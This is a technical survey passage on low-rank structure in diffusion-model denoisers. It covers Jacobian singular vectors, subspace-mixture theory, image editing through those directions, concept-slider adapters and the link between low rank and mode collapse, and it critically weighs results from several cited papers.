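For any data distribution, the Jacobian of the best denoiser at a noisy image x equals the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x, divided by s². Its top singular vectors are therefore the directions in which the clean image is most uncertain given x.

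Whether a diffusion network's Jacobian has low rank depends on whether its output is taken to be the clean image or the noise. Many diffusion networks predict the noise, which is scaled and subtracted from the noisy image to estimate the clean one. If J is the Jacobian of the clean estimate and s is the noise level, the Jacobian of the noise prediction is (I − J)/s. So if J has rank 11 in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the Jacobian of the noise prediction has rank at least 3,061.

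### Several subspaces

Photographs of cars and of faces presumably vary in different ways, so a more realistic model gives each kind of image its own subspace. Take K subspaces of equal dimension with bases U₁, …, U_K, all equally common. The best denoiser is

D(x) = Σ w_k(x) U_kU_kᵀx / (1 + s²),

where the weights w_k add up to one and are proportional to exp(‖U_kᵀx‖² / (2s²(1 + s²))). It projects the noisy image onto every subspace and averages the results, giving more weight to subspaces in which the image has a longer projection.

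Suppose there are two subspaces, and the projections onto them have squared lengths 12 and 4. At s² = 1 the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. At s² = 0.25 nearly all the weight falls on the longer projection, so the denoiser in effect picks a category and then projects. The weights make this denoiser nonlinear, but every output lies in the combined span of the subspaces, so the rank of the Jacobian is at most the sum of their dimensions. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound for subspaces at right angles.

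To test how well such a mixture describes real images, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, computed the average and the leading directions of each class in a dataset, put them into a formula of this kind, and generated images without training a network. They compared these images with those that a trained U-Net, a standard denoiser, produced from the same noise, and repeated the comparison using a single Gaussian fitted to the whole dataset.

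| Dataset | Groups × directions in each | Distance from U-Net images, mixture | Distance, single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 10 × 20 | 57.6 | 72.6 |
| MNIST (digits) | 10 × 20 | 62.5 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 × 200 | 31.3 | 33.6 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 5 × 500 | 35.8 | 36.8 |

For clothing and digits, the mixture's images look much like the U-Net's. For photographs, they share the U-Net's overall layout but lack fine detail, and for faces, the mixture is less than 3% closer to the U-Net than the single Gaussian is. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of whether the whole low-rank account is faithful to the network, and it supports the account only for simple images.

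### Training as subspace clustering

If the denoiser has the low-rank form by design, one can say exactly what training does. With a single subspace and c = 1/(1 + s²), the average loss on a training image xᵢ is

‖xᵢ‖² − c(2 − c)‖Uᵀxᵢ‖² + c²s²r.

Only the middle term depends on the directions in U. Minimising the loss therefore means choosing the subspace in which the training images have the longest projections, which is principal component analysis.

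Wang and colleagues extend this to several subspaces. Training is then equivalent to subspace clustering, which assigns each image to the subspace where its projection is longest and chooses the subspaces to make these projections as long as possible. The proof requires the subspaces to be at right angles to each other. It also replaces the smooth weights with a hard choice of one subspace, based on the clean training image, which a real denoiser never receives.

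The equivalence gives an estimate of how much data a model needs. Without noise in the training images, the minimum number of examples needed to determine one r-dimensional subspace is r. For several subspaces, the required number grows roughly in proportion to r, whereas for arbitrary distributions it can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. But the proof also includes a factor of K⁶, where K is the number of subspaces. This factor is a million for ten subspaces, so the proof gives little guidance on practical dataset sizes.

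Wang and colleagues trained U-Nets on datasets of different sizes and measured the share of generated images that were not near-copies of training images. On artificial data from two subspaces, the share reached 95% at about 50 examples per dimension. On four sets of photographs, reaching 95% took about 630 examples per dimension, or roughly 6,800 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,500 for AFHQ's animal faces.

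The evidence for proportional growth in real images is weak, because the estimated dimensions of the four datasets range only from 10.8 to 16.7. The score also measures novelty rather than quality, so a model that produced meaningless images would score well. Wang and colleagues rely on earlier findings that novelty appears together with a better sign of learning, which is that models trained on separate images produce the same picture from the same noise.

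The estimated dimensions count the singular values that hold 98% of the squared size of a trained denoiser's Jacobian, at the noise level where the count was lowest. CIFAR-10 has an estimated dimension of 10.8, yet the mixture used 200 directions for each of its ten classes and still produced only coarse images. The 10.8 is better understood as the number of directions to which the denoiser responds near one very noisy image, when the noise hides all but the broadest variations.

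### Editing an image through the Jacobian

Chen and colleagues used these directions to edit images. Their method, LOCO Edit, needs no further training and no text:

1. Run the generation process backwards on a photograph, to get a noisy version from which the model would recreate it. They use noise levels between 0.5 and 0.7.
2. Mark a region, such as the eyes, and find the five strongest singular vectors of the Jacobian for that region alone. An iterative method does this without computing the whole table.
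3. Choose one of the five, and remove from it any component along the five directions that most affect the rest of the image.
4. Add a multiple of the result to the noisy image once, then let the model generate as usual.

If the denoiser D is close to linear near the noisy image x, moving a distance λ along an input singular vector v changes the estimated clean image by a fixed pattern:

D(x + λv) ≈ D(x) + λσu.

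A larger λ makes the edit stronger, and a negative one reverses it.

The method relies on low rank and linearity, which Chen and colleagues measured in several models, including convolutional networks and transformers. The Jacobian's effective rank was below a tenth of the number of dimensions for noise levels t from 0.2 to 0.7. For a 64 × 64 colour image, a tenth is still 1,229 directions. The rank was nearly full close to t = 0 and t = 1. Near t = 0, weak variations count almost as much as strong ones, as in the table of factors above. Near t = 1, the result contradicts the simple theory, which predicts low rank at every noise level. Wang and colleagues suggest that trained denoisers are inaccurate near t = 1 because training gives those levels little weight.

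At a noise level of about 0.7, the linear prediction stayed close to the denoiser's actual output, in both length and direction, for steps of length up to 40. Such steps are large, since all the noise in a 32 × 32 colour image has a length of at most about 55. Near t = 0 the linear prediction was much worse. The measurement covers a single estimate of the clean image, and the finished picture depends on many further denoising steps, although Chen and colleagues show examples in which it also changes smoothly with λ.

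Human raters judged 80% of the method's local edits successful, compared with 55% for the best of five alternatives. When the researchers applied a direction found on one image to others, the success rate was 91%, compared with 66% for the next best method. Transfer does test the directions on new inputs, but the datasets make it easier. A direction is a pattern of pixels (the one for eyes looks like a pair of eyes), and it can work on another portrait because the faces are usually in the middle of the picture. Directions still worked after moderate changes in position and shape, and had almost no effect on images that lacked the feature.

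Some changes, such as adding glasses to a face, were hard to find among the singular vectors. For these, Chen and colleagues compared the denoiser's estimates with and without a phrase such as "with glasses" in the prompt, then used the Jacobian to turn the difference into a direction. The singular vectors at an image therefore don't include every change the model can make to it.

### Names for directions

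In the theory, the strongest singular vectors are the directions in which the data varies most, and each need not correspond to a single nameable property. Wang and colleagues examined the first five in a model trained on faces from artworks. Moving along them changed attributes such as gender, hairstyle and colour, while moving in random directions had almost no visible effect.

This control is weak because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only about half a percent of its squared length in the 17-dimensional subspace. Comparing singular vectors with random directions *inside* the subspace would show whether they are easier to name than mixtures of them. The results also depend on the noise level, since Chen and colleagues got coarse edits at high noise and finer ones at low noise.

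Even if we could name a direction perfectly, we would learn little about how the network produces the image. The Jacobian describes how the output changes with the input, so any two networks that compute the same function have the same Jacobian. One network could store the matrix UUᵀ in a single layer and another could compute the same function through fifty nonlinear layers, and their Jacobians would have identical singular vectors. Wen and colleagues raised the opposite problem for weights, where one matrix was compatible with two different functions.

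If both networks were ideal denoisers, the data alone would determine these directions. A "smile" direction then shows that smiles vary among the training images and that the model has learned this variation, but not which layers detect a mouth, how they place it on the face, or whether the network represents smiling as a separate feature.

A measurement by Chen and colleagues inside a network illustrates the gap. In a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10, the Jacobian from the noisy image to the narrowest layer also had low rank. But when they changed that layer and held the noisy image fixed, the estimated clean image hardly changed. Any directions we could name in this layer would therefore account for little of the output, at least when the changes are small.

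### Adapters as sliders

A different approach is to choose the name first and train a direction to match it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, did this with low-rank adapters. For an age slider, they trained an adapter so that the model's noise prediction for "person" becomes

prediction(person) + η × [prediction(old person) − prediction(young person)],

where the predictions on the right come from the original model and η sets the strength. A user can then scale the adapter by any number, including a negative one, to make people look older or younger. Because age prompts can also shift gender or race, the training repeats the comparison with prompts that name different groups.

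The low-rank constraint made a measurable difference. The table compares the full method with versions that each lack one component, using 2,500 images for the age slider.

| Measure | Complete method | Without the group prompts | Without the low-rank limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change towards the requested age | 3.93 | 3.39 | 3.18 |
| Visual difference from the original image | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
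| Images in which race or gender changed | 10% | 36% | 19% |

Without the rank limit, the edit was slightly weaker and changed the rest of the image far more. The group prompts did more than low rank to prevent changes in race and gender.

Sliders can also correct faults. Raters saw distorted hands in 62% of images from Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, and in 22% of images made with a slider for realistic hands. Gandikota and colleagues also combined up to 50 sliders in one image. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes a small adapter that switches the lights in a scene on when applied with one sign and off when applied with the other.

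A slider is easy to understand because a person chose its prompts, but the directions inside it are as unexplained as those of any other adapter. *CASL* (2026), which interprets diffusion models through sparse features, reproduced the method for comparison using rank-four adapters on many linear and convolutional layers, so a single slider can contain many directions. *FreeSliders* (2025) achieves similar control without training an adapter, so a readable slider doesn't depend on low-rank weights, even if low rank improves trained sliders.

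### A space of adapters

With enough adapters, researchers can also look for directions in the space the adapters form. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) fine-tuned one diffusion model about 65,000 times, each time on pictures of a different synthetic person. Each fine-tuning used rank-one adapters with about 100,000 numbers in total. The paper treated each set of adapters as a point, reduced the points to their first 1,000 principal components, and fitted linear classifiers for labelled attributes such as gender or narrow eyes. Moving a person's adapters at right angles to a classifier's boundary changes that attribute in every generated picture of the person.

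These edits preserved identity better than sliders did. When the edit narrowed a person's eyes, face-recognition similarity to the original was 0.72 with this method, 0.53 with a slider and 0.52 with a changed prompt. The space also helped with learning a person from one photograph. Ordinary rank-one training gave an identity score of 0.43, while training restricted to combinations of the existing adapters' principal components gave 0.64. Training on several photographs gave 0.69.

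This work involves two kinds of low-dimensional structure. Each adapter has rank one by design, while the principal components describe how people differ, and each component changes many matrices at once, like the directions of the training path that Xu studied. The labels come from the classifiers, so they inherit correlations in the data, such as the one between gender and facial hair. The directions became less entangled as the number of models grew, but people with rare combinations of features remained hard to represent.

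### Readable maps without low rank

Some of the most interpretable results from diffusion models come from attention layers, but low rank doesn't necessarily explain them. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) produces maps that show where a concept such as "dragon" or "sky" appears in a picture. It uses image generators such as Flux, in which words and image patches pass through the same attention layers.

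Helbling and colleagues add a token for each concept. These tokens attend to the image patches and to one another, but the patches and the prompt don't attend to them, so adding them doesn't change the picture. In each layer, the method takes the dot product of every patch's attention output with every concept's. A softmax over the concepts turns these scores into a map for each concept, and the maps are averaged over the layers. On a benchmark of real photographs with outlined objects, the maps located the objects better than 11 other methods that also needed no training for the task.

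The maps are readable because each column in the table of dot products starts from a known word and each row has a known place in the picture. The method does not rely on low rank, since it involves no SVD and discards no directions. With five concepts, the table has only five columns and so has rank at most five, but the same would be true of random vectors.

Comparing a map with the outlines tests whether it is in the right place, but a correctly placed map may not explain how the model drew the object. The maps show that the patches contain information about the concept. The added tokens do not influence the picture, so testing whether the model uses that information would require changing the patches themselves.

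### Low rank and missing kinds of images

Low rank can also mean that a model has failed to learn part of its data. In mode collapse, a generator produces only some of the kinds of examples in its training set. *Mode Collapse Emerges from Low-Rank Biases in the Learning Dynamics* (ICML 2026) connects this failure to the rank of the gradient. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument in detail.

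Diffusion models generate data by moving a point gradually from noise to data. As in the networks that Zangrando and colleagues studied, the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per input, but here the inputs come from every stage of the movement. If either the inputs or the loss gradients with respect to the matrix's outputs span few directions, the weight gradient has low rank and the matrix learns along few directions at a time.

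The outcome depends on the training objective. Brandon and colleagues first trained a linear model with an objective that heavily penalises implausible samples but hardly penalises missing a whole group. To succeed, the model had to rotate each starting cluster of points onto its own target, and each rotation requires two dimensions of the weight matrix. Some runs learned only some of the rotations and sent two clusters to the same target. Their matrices had a lower effective rank, measured as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest. These collapsed solutions were stable, so longer training would not have fixed them, even though all the groups were equally common and the model could represent the correct solution.

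Flow matching, the objective used for Flux, did not have this problem in the linear model, but it learned rare groups late. In a two-layer linear network, the time needed to learn a group is inversely proportional to its share of the data. With shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, the rarest group takes about 90 times as long to learn as the most common. In a small nonlinear network the delay grew more slowly, and halving the rarest group's share increased the time needed to learn it by about 65%. The effective rank of that network's first layer rose each time it learned another group, much like the gradual increase in rank that Boix-Adserà and colleagues found in transformers. If training stops early, the model will have lower rank and will not have learned the rare groups.

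Mode collapse may have causes other than rank. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (Cui, Pehlevan and Lu, 2025) traces it, in a two-layer network, to an architecture that does not suit the data. Brandon and colleagues rule out this cause in their linear experiments by making sure the network can represent the right answer. But their models are small, and their data are artificial apart from a test on handwritten digits. They suggest monitoring effective rank during training as an early warning of collapse, but leave open how to prevent it.

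This result means that a generator can have only a few nameable directions because it has lost some of the variety in its training data. If a generator trained on animal photographs varies only along directions for dogs and cats, an analyst should check whether it can still produce rarer animals before concluding that the data are simple.
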